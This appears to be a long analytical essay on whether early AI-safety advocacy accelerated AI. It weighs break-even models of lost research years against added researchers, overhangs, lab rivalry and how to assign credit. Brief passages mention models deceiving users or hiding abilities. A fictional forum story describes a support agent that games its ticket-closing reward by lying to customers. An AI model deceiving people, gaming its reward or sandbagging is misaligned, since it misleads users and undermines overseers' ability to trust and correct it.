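In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that about half of alignment researchers should work mainly on delaying dangerous AI rather than on alignment, for example by showing people at the labs why advanced models might deceive them. They called this "buying time". They reasoned that a researcher adds one person's work, while a delay gives more time to the whole field, including its few best researchers, each of whom might be worth more than 50 to 100 median ones.

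A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum turned the argument into a rule. If p researchers are at work and someone delays powerful AI by m years, the field gains m × p researcher-years. If that person could otherwise have done n years of average research before powerful AI arrived, buying time is the better choice when

m × p > n

With 300 researchers and ten years left, the delay m has to exceed 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. Someone who works on the problem for those ten years and delays AI by two weeks has therefore done more than an average researcher.

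Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. In a field of 300 people, this means that each person who spends a decade on buying time would produce a delay of 18 days to two months. They were already revising the estimate when they published it and did not show how they had reached it.

A commenter called Linch made the main numerical objection on the forum's copy of *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). Linch had heard that there were about 300 alignment researchers, and guessed that perhaps 30,000 people were trying to make AI more capable. Slowing down a group 100 times larger looked about 100 times less efficient than adding to the small one. Another participant replied that the larger group's size makes both approaches harder and so cancels out.

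The number of capabilities researchers doesn't change the value of a delay, which is still m × p, but it does change how hard the delay is to achieve. If AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, delaying AI by 12 days in ten years means removing 1/300 of their effort, or 100 of the 30,000 researchers for the whole decade. A new law or a change in one lab's policy might have an effect that large, but few people could achieve it by talking to engineers one at a time.

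By the same rule, speeding AI up by 12 days cancels out an average safety researcher's ten-year career. The early field would have had to send about 100 extra ordinary recruits into capabilities research for a decade to cause that much acceleration. A single research leader could cause it by persuading a company to train a large model slightly earlier. If a leader brought powerful AI forward by three months, a field of 300 would lose 75 researcher-years, or seven to eight ten-year careers.

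Oliver Habryka, replying to Larsen and colleagues, doubted that people who set out to buy time would usually gain any. He thought that telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it, so that they have a say in how others use it. He also thought that talented people who had joined the labs to gain influence had mainly helped the labs build AGI faster. If he is right, m was often negative for people who were trying to make it positive. He called this a quick "rant" and gave no figures. His account does fit OpenAI, whose founders wanted someone other than Google to build AI first.

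### How many capabilities researchers does one safety researcher offset?

The training programme MATS has twice suggested how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher makes up for. In 2023, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* said that one extra median safety researcher from the programme would make up for five to ten extra median capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers work on things that do little to bring AGI closer, such as image generation, and that safety research has more easy discoveries left. In the forum debate of March 2026, someone from MATS put the break-even point at about one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, but conceded that one to ten wasn't "crazy".

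A short calculation shows where figures like these could come from. Let N be the number of safety researchers and C the number of capabilities researchers. Suppose that increasing N by 1% speeds up safety research by k%, and increasing C by 1% speeds up AI progress by j%. One extra safety researcher then offsets

(k / j) × (C / N)

extra capabilities researchers. With Linch's numbers, C/N is 100. If both kinds of research respond equally well to extra people, k equals j, and one safety researcher offsets 100 capabilities researchers. This matches the 2026 figure. If safety research is harder to divide up, so that k is 0.2 and j is 0.5, the answer falls to 40. To get down to five or ten with the same headcounts, extra people would have to be ten to 20 times less useful in safety than in capabilities.

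The figure of five to ten therefore looks cautious, at least for a training programme that mostly produces safety researchers. But neither rate covers someone who founds or steers a lab, so to judge the early field we have to compare the time lost with the whole increase in safety research.

### A break-even point for the early field

Suppose that in a world without early field-building, N₀ people would do safety research for T years before powerful AI arrived. With early field-building, there are N₁ researchers, but AI arrives a years sooner, so they have only T − a years. Suppose also that the amount of useful research done each year is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power k, which measures how well the work divides among more people:

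- At k = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress.
- At k = 0.5, doubling the number adds about 41%.
- At k = 0.2, doubling the number adds about 15%.
- At k = 0, extra researchers add nothing.

The two worlds do the same amount of useful research if

(T − a) × N₁^k = T × N₀^k

Solving this for a gives the break-even acceleration:

a = T(1 − (N₀ / N₁)^k)

The early field increased the total amount of useful safety research if it sped AI up by less than this, and reduced it if the speedup was larger.

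This example uses 1,000 researchers with the early field, 400 without it, and ten years before powerful AI. About 1,000 people worked on AI safety in 2025, but the other two figures are assumptions. Nobody knows how many people would have joined anyway, and the time left could easily be five years or 20. The last column of the table uses the same 400 researchers and ten years to show how many more people it would take to offset an acceleration of exactly one year.

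| Returns to extra researchers (k) | Break-even acceleration with 1,000 researchers | Extra researchers needed to replace one lost year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 44 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 years | 94 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 years | 277 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 years | 747 |
| 0 | None | No number is enough |

The evidence on deep learning suggested a speed-up of one to four years. If k is 1, the extra researchers more than make up for even four years. If k is 0.5, they make up for most of the range, and if k is 0.2, only for the lower part. The break-even value of k is about 0.11 for a one-year speed-up, 0.24 for two years, and 0.56 for four.

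The guess about N₀ matters about as much. If 700 of the 1,000 researchers would have joined without the early field, the break-even acceleration falls to 1.6 years at k = 0.5 and to 0.7 years at k = 0.2. If only 100 would have joined, it rises to 6.8 and 3.7 years. The acceleration that a defender of early field-building can accept therefore depends heavily on whether concern about AI would have spread without its early writers.

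The break-even acceleration is proportional to T, the time left until powerful AI, so halving T halves every break-even value in the table. If powerful AI would have been only five years away, the extra researchers would have had less time to make up for the acceleration the early field caused.

The model is crude. It uses a fixed number of researchers, although the real number has grown every year, and it leaves out laws, public awareness and money. It also assumes that the early field changed the number of researchers but not their quality. Even so, it shows what critics and defenders would have to measure to settle this part of their argument.

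### Why serial work matters so much

Parallel research is work that people can split up and do at the same time. If a lab wants to test a model for 100 kinds of dangerous behaviour, ten teams can each take ten and finish in roughly a tenth of the time. Serial research is work in which each step depends on the one before, so extra people can't shorten it much.

Suppose that making AI safe requires three discoveries, that each takes three years, and that researchers can't start looking for the next until they understand the last. They need nine years, so they finish if they have ten. If powerful AI arrives two years sooner, they have only eight and don't finish, even with ten times as many people. This is worse than the formula allows for, because in the formula extra people always help a little unless k is exactly zero.

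Some alignment researchers think the hardest part of their problem resembles episodes in mathematics and physics in which people worked for years with slightly wrong concepts before someone, often from a younger generation, found better ones. If they are right, the early field's most harmful mistake would have been giving up years in exchange for more researchers.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell examines the same limit in research on AI itself. He points out that doubling the number of workers and machines can always at least double the output of goods, because the added ones can repeat what the others do, but doubling the number of researchers may not double progress, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

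In his example, engineers are trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat this several times. Better tools can relax this limit. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line could let many engineers test their ideas at once.

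Safety research has had a similar change of tools. Before about 2020, researchers had few capable models to study, so many of them worked on theory, which is hard to divide. They can now run experiments on models that sometimes deceive their users, and hundreds of people can run different experiments at the same time. This suggests that k has risen and that recent recruits add more than the same number would have added in 2010. Since summer 2022, MATS has tried to take advantage of this by making safety research as parallel as its supply of mentors and good applicants prudently allows, though it thinks slower, more careful growth would be wiser if powerful AI were further away.

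Extra people can also help without making any one project faster. Suppose each approach to alignment has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. With ten approaches, the chance that at least one works is 65%, and with 25 it is 93%. A larger field will also probably include more of the rare researchers whom Larsen and colleagues considered valuable. But each approach needs enough time. If a good one takes 15 years to develop and powerful AI arrives in 12, trying 25 is no better than trying ten.

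The approaches may not be independent either. Trammell notes that copies of an AI system tend to make the same mistakes, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Human recruits differ much more than copies do, but the early field found many of its people among readers of the same essays and members of similar student groups, so their guesses about what to study may have been wrong in similar ways. If so, 1,000 of these researchers would contribute less than 1,000 people with more varied training.

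Nobody has measured k for safety research. Trammell says the limits on parallel research in general have "barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. That would be a useful start, though a well-defined problem such as improving a training program is probably easier to divide up than inventing a theory of alignment.

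Extreme values of k are hard to believe. A value close to 1 would mean that researchers almost never duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, and a value close to 0 would mean that ten people achieve about as much as 1,000. A value between 0.2 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for the whole field. With k in that range, the early field in the illustration breaks even at a speed-up of between 1.7 and 3.7 years, which falls inside the likely range.

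### How much risk does an extra year remove?

The amount of research matters only because research might prevent a catastrophe, so it would help to know how much a year of research reduces that risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates a reduction of about one percentage point.

The paper puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if superintelligent AI had appeared in 2022. This is a guess between 90% or more, for a world with no alignment work, and 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI this century, which assumes that people will make a serious effort to reduce it. The paper then assumes steady progress, so that removing one percentage point of risk a year would solve the problem in about 50 years. It describes both figures as very uncertain, and they are meant to be right only to within a factor of ten.

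Combining this estimate with the break-even model shows roughly how much is at stake. If 400 researchers remove one point of risk a year, they remove ten points in ten years. Suppose the early field raised the number to 1,000 and brought AI forward by two years. At k = 0.5, the larger field would remove 12.6 points in eight years, 2.6 more than without the early field. At k = 0.2, it would remove only 9.6 points, so the early field would have raised the risk by 0.4. These differences are small and the numbers are uncertain, but even a point or two of extinction risk is a very large harm or benefit.

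Progress may not be steady. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the example of a risk that falls by a tenth each year, so a year removes five percentage points if the risk is 50% but only one if it is 10%. On this model, people who expect a high risk should worry much more about a given acceleration than people who expect a low one.

A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* thinks the period that matters runs from when people understand roughly how to build AGI to when strong superintelligence arrives. The commenter guesses that each doubling of this period is worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. By this estimate, a lost year matters more when the period is short. Cutting it from two years to one would lose the full 0.5% to 1%, while cutting it from ten years to nine would lose only about 0.1%.

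Other people expect much more from a delay. In the comments on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), an essay on people who want faster AI, one reader thought that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less, used for safety work, could cut the risk in half. If the risk started at 50%, a five-year pause that halved it would remove an average of five percentage points per year. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

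A third participant, Logan Riggs, calculated how much a delay would have to reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 1% of the world's people die each year, and some of them might live if powerful AI brought new medicines sooner. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore want a one-year delay only if it reduces the risk by more than one percentage point. The 2022 paper's estimate is almost exactly at this threshold. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept the same delay for a much smaller reduction.

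No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so none of these figures comes from observing how safety research affected the risk. They range from 0.1 to five points a year, a factor of about 50, and the lowest and highest also rest on different assumptions about when the year falls. An estimate of the early field's effect in points of risk therefore can't be more precise than one in years of research, and is probably much less precise.

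### Did the early field lose early time or late time?

Paul Christiano thought that losing time in the early years mattered little, because so little work to reduce the risk was going on in 2018. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he also expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can't watch a model deceive people or cheat to get a high score until then.

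If Christiano is right, the break-even model overstates the harm of speeding up AI before 2020, because it treats a lost year as an average year. He worked on the systems he was judging and had an incentive to judge their harm small, but the growth of the field supports his view that less work gets done in early years. If the number of researchers grows by 21% a year, as it has on the technical side of the field since 2010, the first year of a decade accounts for less than 4% of the decade's work and the last year for about 20%.

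Which of those years the field loses depends on why people join it. New students arrive at university groups every autumn, whatever AI can do by then. If most recruits come this way, earlier AI doesn't bring them in sooner, so the field loses its last year, when it would have been largest. Other people join because a new model has impressed or frightened them. If they make up most recruits, earlier AI also brings them in earlier, and the field loses one of the years when hardly anyone was working in it. The loss is more than five times as large when the field loses its last year.

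University groups brought many people into the field, but it also grew much faster after 2020, when language models had become impressive. Faster AI progress therefore presumably attracted some safety researchers. A fair comparison that counts those researchers as recruits of the early field must also account for the earlier arrival of the models that attracted them.

Supporters of serial research have a good reply to Christiano. If alignment needs a long chain of ideas, a year near the start is worth as much as a year near the end, however few people are working, because later steps can't begin until earlier ones are done. A handful of researchers in 2012 might then have been as useful as hundreds in 2026. Christiano's view is more plausible for work that needs capable models, and the serial view is more plausible for work that needs new concepts.

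Larsen and colleagues also thought that time gained late was worth more than time gained early. They distinguished between slowing AI progress in general, for example by publishing fewer discoveries, and stopping near the end because a test has shown that a model is dangerous. A general slowdown gives researchers more time for work that has to be done in sequence. A late stop does that too, and by then researchers know what kind of system they have to make safe and can use AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that a year of alignment research with these assistants would be worth five to ten years without them.

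Suppose that ten years remain and that AI help makes the last one worth seven ordinary years. The decade then contains 16 ordinary years' worth of research. An ordinary year is about 6% of that total, and the last year is about 44%. In the break-even model, raising the number of researchers from 400 to 1,000 makes up for losing an ordinary year if k is above 0.07. The same increase makes up for losing the last year only if k is above 0.63, which is higher than most of the evidence on parallel work suggests.

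Most of the acceleration that critics trace to the early field happened before AI could help much with research, so most of the lost time was probably of the less valuable kind. But the early field may have shortened the last stage by helping to create several labs that race each other, since a company with close rivals is less willing to stop when a test goes badly. If the last year is worth seven ordinary years, losing two months of it does more harm than losing a whole ordinary year.

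### When are extra researchers worth most?

A safety researcher's value also depends on when powerful AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean how much good a person or donation can be expected to do if a given date turns out to be right.

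The note finds that leverage over preventing an AI takeover is probably highest if AI comes in two to ten years. People who can start useful work immediately have the most leverage at the short end of that range, because the danger is greater if AI comes soon, fewer others will have had time to respond, and people will be in shorter supply than money. Donations have the most leverage at the longer end, because new organisations need time to grow and train staff.

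Forethought also expects a future without a takeover to be worth about 30% to 50% more if full automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point before 2035 would therefore have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points before 2027 to do as much good. The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers may be able to do this.

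This is useful advice for someone choosing a career, but a poor defence of acceleration. If the early field made AI arrive sooner, it may have made each safety researcher more valuable by leaving more danger for them to reduce, but their greater value doesn't make the world safer. The field can claim that its recruits were ready when the arrival date moved closer, since a world with the same date and no recruits would have had little time to train any.

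Longer timelines would also have given those recruits time to multiply. Forethought says that effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year, as members recruited newcomers, researchers trained other researchers and donors' investments gained value. At those rates, a group of 400 would take four to ten years to reach 1,000. A field that started smaller but had several more years could therefore catch up with a larger one, provided that someone started the growth.

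### What AI researchers would change

If AI systems could do alignment research, the amount of safety work would depend less on how many people the field had recruited. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, with no hiring process. If researchers had such systems for long enough before superintelligence arrived, they could do more research in that period than in all the years before it.

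The limit on parallel work would still apply. In the simple model, multiplying the research workforce by 100 multiplies progress by only 2.5 if k is 0.2, and by ten if k is 0.5. Larsen and colleagues guess that AI help makes a year five to ten times as valuable, which would fit a 100-fold increase in the workforce if k were between 0.35 and 0.5. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share notes and code without years of training. But some experiments would still have to wait for the results of others, and a million copies that all favour the same mistaken idea could waste a lot of computing power.

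Early human work could keep some of its value in such a period. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a line of research may be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it, because AI systems could later take it over. If the early field's theorists left behind a good question, a partial proof or a clear account of why an approach fails, AI systems might develop in months what would have taken people decades. This would help offset the harm done by early field-building.

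If AI systems did most of the safety research, lost early years would matter less, because the systems could get through some steps that must be done in sequence faster than people. But someone would still have to check whether their results were right. A system that can't yet be trusted may produce a convincing argument that it is safe, and checking that argument could take human experts longer than the system took to write it. Experienced people could then become scarcer, and the early field's recruits more valuable.

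Forethought doubts that funders could spend tens of billions of dollars well on short timelines, because there would be too few trained people and too little time to hire more. Money would also become more useful if there were a long enough period with controlled, human-level AI researchers, since a donor could pay for thousands of them at once. The donors whom the early field persuaded might then matter more than the researchers it recruited, but only if the acceleration it helped to cause left them enough time to spend the money.

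## Would a world without early warnings have been better prepared?

The case against acceleration assumes that people would have used the extra years to prepare. Asya Bergal doubted this in March 2026, arguing that without the early field, AI would have developed more slowly but people would have faced the same danger with less awareness of it. Whether she is right depends mainly on when people would have started preparing and how much time they would have had left.

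### A world in which nobody worried

A short story on the Effective Altruism Forum is set in a world without early warnings. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Geoffrey Hinton never becomes worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. AlexNet still appears, and Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs use deep learning for translation, advertising and traffic routing. They also have the Transformer, but nobody talks about general intelligence or spends heavily on larger models.

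Cloud companies start selling language models as a dull business service, and the public learns about them in 2025, when help-desk queues shrink. The sellers don't train on human ratings, because that is expensive, and leave customers to deal with bad outputs. One telephone company rewards its AI customer-service agent for closing tickets quickly, and the agent learns to tell people that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. After accidents like this, companies install dashboards and keep using the models, and governments write rules for one kind of failure at a time.

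In this story, hobbyists are the first to train much larger models, and the big companies quietly copy them. By early 2027 the companies are spending billions of dollars on models that run on 2027 chips. The models hide some of their abilities, but nobody checks. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months, ends in roughly the same place. In the world without early warnings, progress starts more slowly and finishes more suddenly, and people have hardly prepared.

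The writer admits that "none of this is evidence". The story's argument is that somebody eventually notices that scale works, that a late discoverer would advance faster on better chips, and that nobody would have raised the safety questions by then. The claim about scale has some historical support, since Baidu had found much of the pattern by 2017. The claim about chips is also reasonable.

Much of the rest is imagined, and some of it is doubtful. DeepMind's founders would probably have started their company anyway. Companies selling models would have had a commercial reason to try human feedback, because it makes a model easier to use. The writer also invents a deal to supply enough chips for the sudden finish. In it, ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others during the pandemic. Without that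 deal, the companies would have caught up more slowly.

The biggest assumption is that no one would have become alarmed about AI without early warnings. Language models alarmed Hinton, so similar ones would probably have alarmed at least a few scientists even without those warnings. Those scientists would have had no institutes, donors or trained recruits, and would have needed years to get them. It is therefore plausible that preparation would have started late, but not that it would never have started.

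### How long is the gap between first models and powerful AI?

Starting safety work late does less harm if powerful AI also arrives late. In a 2023 forum discussion about OpenAI, one participant argued that most alignment research done before language models would have been a dead end, because it pictured AI as much like an ordinary computer program. If so, the useful time for safety research begins when researchers have capable models to study, and showing the world such models early could give them more of that time.

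If the early field brought the first impressive models forward by m years and powerful AI forward by a years, the gap between them grew by m − a years.

In the example below, the field brought the first impressive models forward from the end of 2025 to the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so m is three. Another participant guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later, but called the figure "eyeballing". In the example, powerful AI arrives at the end of 2032, a date chosen only for illustration, so the gap with the early field is ten years.

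| Powerful AI brought forward by | Its arrival without the field | Gap without the field | Gain from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | End of 2032 | 7 years | 3 years |
| 1.5 years | Middle of 2034 | 8.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | End of 2035 | 10 years | None |
| 4 years | End of 2036 | 11 years | Loss of 1 year |

The participant who made the guess described two extreme cases. If the price of computing alone decides when powerful AI arrives, early language models don't change the date, and people gain all three years. If progress depends only on finding ideas in the right order, people gain no time, because discovering language models early makes everything after them happen earlier too. The participant thought the real world was closer to the second case, because language models are impressive and useful enough to attract the money that leads to AGI, so powerful AI should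 follow them after a fairly predictable time.

Paul Christiano expected that speeding up early models would bring powerful AI forward by a smaller amount. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because chip development, training new staff and building products all take time. A partial shift seems more likely than a full year's shift or, given how much investment followed ChatGPT, no shift at all. But nobody has measured how much of the early speedup carries over to powerful AI.

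The estimates in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* allow a small version of the same calculation. If GPT-4 would have alerted the public anyway, ChatGPT did so at most 15 weeks earlier. Subtracting Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks of acceleration leaves a gain of at most 11 to 14 weeks. With Oliver Habryka's estimate of eight to 16 weeks, the best possible result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one.

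A longer gap can still be a bad bargain, because the world also loses time before the first models appear. If one of those early years is worth a fraction w of a later one, the world loses w × m and gains m − a. It comes out ahead only if

a < m(1 − w)

If m is three years and early years are worth half as much as later ones, the field can make powerful AI arrive up to 1.5 years sooner without a net loss. If early years are worth only a tenth as much, the limit is 2.7 years. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was worth at most a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. In a world without early warnings, the early years might be worth even less, because hardly anyone would be working on safety then. The formula counts only time, not any people or ideas the field added.

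Preparedness depends on public alarm as well as time. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought Google was about six months from releasing its own chatbot. The participant suggested that if ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and GPT-4 hadn't arrived in quick succession, the public might have got used to AI gradually and never become alarmed. The same person quoted a private objection that the alarm might have come at the same stage of AI development anyway. If so, OpenAI made the alarm come earlier but didn't give people more time to act on it.

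Christiano thought the world would probably be better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. The technology of early 2023 might then have arrived in 2018, but eight years after GPT-3 instead of about three, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and further growth would have been slower. He thought faster progress was good on balance until about GPT-3 and probably bad afterwards. Staff at Conjecture, who were arguing with him about acceleration, agreed but put the change at about GPT-2.

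If they are right, DeepMind's early start did little harm and may have helped. The case against the early field would then depend mostly on the large bet on language models in 2019 and 2020 and its consequences.

### Would a delay have stored up faster progress?

Christiano argues, in part, that a delay builds up an overhang. Chips can get cheaper while nobody uses them for large models, and useful methods can go untried. People may also underestimate what existing models can do, invest too little, and then increase their investment very suddenly when they find out. In each case, some of the time gained early is lost later, when it would be more valuable.

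OpenAI built its plans partly on this idea. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, the company's strategy assumes that the safest path is for AGI to arrive soon and capabilities to rise gradually. A shorter wait leaves less time for cheap computing to accumulate. One reader objected that companies could still spend far more on computing in the next few years, which would leave plenty of room for a sudden increase when an early AGI arrived. An early arrival may therefore reduce the overhang in chips but leave a larger one in spending.

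Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and that this made progress much slower. Christiano replied that labs had often discussed the idea and that it became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it. He thought any delay had almost no effect on timelines.

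Conjecture's general point is sound even if its example is weak. A safety researcher who finds a trick that makes models more capable doesn't have to publish it just to preempt others who might find it later. Withholding it gains some time now, which the researcher has to weigh against a faster jump in capabilities later.

One commenter described a case in which using up the overhang would clearly help. Suppose powerful AI is exactly ten years away, and pressing a button delivers the next five years of progress today, followed by five years with none. Researchers could study the better models for five extra years, and powerful AI would still arrive on the original date. But real advances attract money and staff, so progress would not stop for those five years.

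It is also unclear how often overhangs occur. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After someone put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

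The search is good evidence against assuming that a ban on AI would end in a sudden jump, but it applies less well to a world without the early field. AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift bans completely and because bans drive away investors and students. Neither explanation applies if there is no ban and people simply don't try a large language model. Optical fibre may be a better comparison. Its progress slowed because the next design needed three changes at once, and after engineers had made all three, performance rose quickly to its previous trend.

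Another of its explanations does apply here. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones, so these chips would have improved more slowly if there had been less demand for AI.

A different AI Impacts researcher reported preliminary work that counts against Christiano more directly. In a small set of data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the rate of later progress. If that is true of language models, developing them sooner would not have caused the slowdown Christiano expected. The researcher had not done rigorous statistics, and most of the data came from technologies whose progress was not yet slowing.

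Conjecture also questioned whether large general-purpose language models were inevitable. It thought researchers might instead have divided problems among smaller, specialised systems, which it considered safer. But several large companies had the means to try a very large model, and one of them probably would have eventually. A delay might therefore have led to some faster progress later, but not enough for AI in the quiet story to catch up by 2027.

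### Who would have built it instead?

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, discussed why people who fear AI mostly befriend the companies that build it, while environmentalists fight oil companies. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would work best on those most capable of feeling shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that companies that cared less about safety would then take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He made up the dates and noted that a 30-year gap might change the answer.

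Defenders of the early field can argue that without founders who worried about AI, powerful AI might come later but from people who see no danger in it. Whether that is worse depends on how much safer a worried company is than an unworried one. If each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, OpenAI would have to be more than four points safer than Facebook to make up for building powerful AI four years earlier. If each year lowers it by five points, OpenAI would have to be more than 20 points safer.

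The participant who guessed three to seven years also rated OpenAI at about the 90th percentile of companies that might have built AGI. The participant gave it credit for its unusual structure and for its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI first and to help that rival. Releasing ChatGPT earned it no credit, because almost any company would have wanted to sell such a product. The participant still didn't think OpenAI was good enough to make up for the lost years. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which suggests the rating may have been too high.

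Critics can also deny that Facebook was the likely alternative. Alexander himself thought founding OpenAI had probably started a race against DeepMind. He wrote that a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace. Without OpenAI, DeepMind might have had such a lead, and Hassabis has said that it might be best to pause as AI approaches superintelligence. But according to Alexander, Google had been taking away DeepMind's independence, so Hassabis might not have been free to pause.

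Habryka feared that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leaders of the existing AGI labs, and thought regulation would be much harder once both were investing heavily. Someone replied that large companies often welcome costly rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that a wave of startling products might make voters want regulation. In a world without early warnings, Google and Microsoft would have led the race from the beginning. The early field may have brought them into the race sooner, but they would probably have joined it anyway.

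Companies that don't believe in AGI have little reason to test whether a model is deceiving them, but they also have less reason to hurry. Google kept LaMDA from the public for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI's founders planned for safety because they feared AGI, but the same fear made them want to beat Google.

Rivalry between labs matters most near the end of AGI development, when many people would like the leading lab to stop and check its work. Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that under many assumptions it would be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Close rivals would have to agree on such a pause. The early field helped create several of those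 rivals, and it also helped lead many of the people now asking for an agreement to take up the cause.

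## How should credit and blame be shared among joint causes?

No early advocate founded a frontier lab alone. OpenAI needed rich backers, skilled researchers and a reason to exist, and its founders' fear of Google might have been reason enough without any warnings about AI. Depending on which of several methods is used to measure each cause's contribution to a joint result, the same advocate's share can range from nothing to the whole effect.

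To compare the methods, suppose a lab brings powerful AI forward by 12 months. The lab needs a funder, a team of researchers and an argument that motivates them, which AI risk advocates have spread. If any one of the three were missing, nobody would start the lab and powerful AI would arrive on its original date.

In a second version, the founders also fear a rival company, and would have started the lab for that reason even if they had never heard the argument. The lab still needs the funder and the researchers, but now needs only one of the two motives.

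### What would have happened otherwise

The simplest method is to measure each cause's counterfactual impact. In the first version of the example, the lab would not exist if any one of the funder, the researchers or the argument were removed, so each has an impact of 12 months. These impacts add up to 36 months, though AI arrives only 12 months sooner.

Several causes can each be fully responsible for the same result. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, gives the example of a debate in which two of three judges vote for a speaker. The speaker and those two judges each made the whole difference to the result, so three people are fully responsible for one victory. Each estimate of responsibility compares the actual world with a different alternative, so there is no reason to add the estimates up. A critic can say that the advocates lost the world 12 months, and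 that the funder did too, but not that together they lost it 24.

The figures can also add up to too little. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time, so neither had much counterfactual impact on its invention. In the second version of the lab example, the advocates' argument and the founders' fear of the rival each have zero impact because either would have led to the lab without the other, although the lab would not exist without at least one of them. The 12-month speed-up is overdetermined with respect to its motive, meaning that either motive alone would have produced it.

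We rarely know for certain that a substitute would have worked. If there was a 75% chance that fear of the rival would have been enough, the advocates' expected impact is a quarter of 12 months, or three months. A defender who shows that someone else would probably have started the lab reduces the advocates' expected impact, but not to zero.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. The post argues that teams undervalue their joint effort if each counts only its chance of being the sole success. One commenter replies that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that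 knows the other two will go ahead whatever it does. But if the others are making the same calculation, all three might give up, and then the figure is wrong.

### Parfit's case against equal shares

Giving each party an equal share of the 12 months, four months each, would keep the total from reaching 36. Parfit (1984) calls this the "share of the total" view in *Reasons and Persons* and argues that it gives very bad advice.

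In his first example, floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You and four others are available. If you join them, your share is 20 lives. If you go elsewhere, you can save ten other people on your own. Under the share-of-the-total view, you should join, because 20 is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so if you join them, ten people die whom you could have saved.

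His second example shows the opposite problem. Only four people are available, all four are needed, and you could save 50 other people by leaving. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so on this view you should leave, even though 100 people would die and you would save only 50.

Parfit concludes that the act that benefits people most is the one that results in the greatest total benefit. This is the counterfactual rule, and he accepts that under it each of the four rescuers in the second example counts as saving all 100 miners.

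The counterfactual rule seems to excuse people too easily when the harm would have happened without any one of them. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person makes a difference given what the other does. Parfit keeps the rule but adds that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. He specifies the smallest group to exclude uninvolved people such as Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if Astaire and the two killers had all acted differently.

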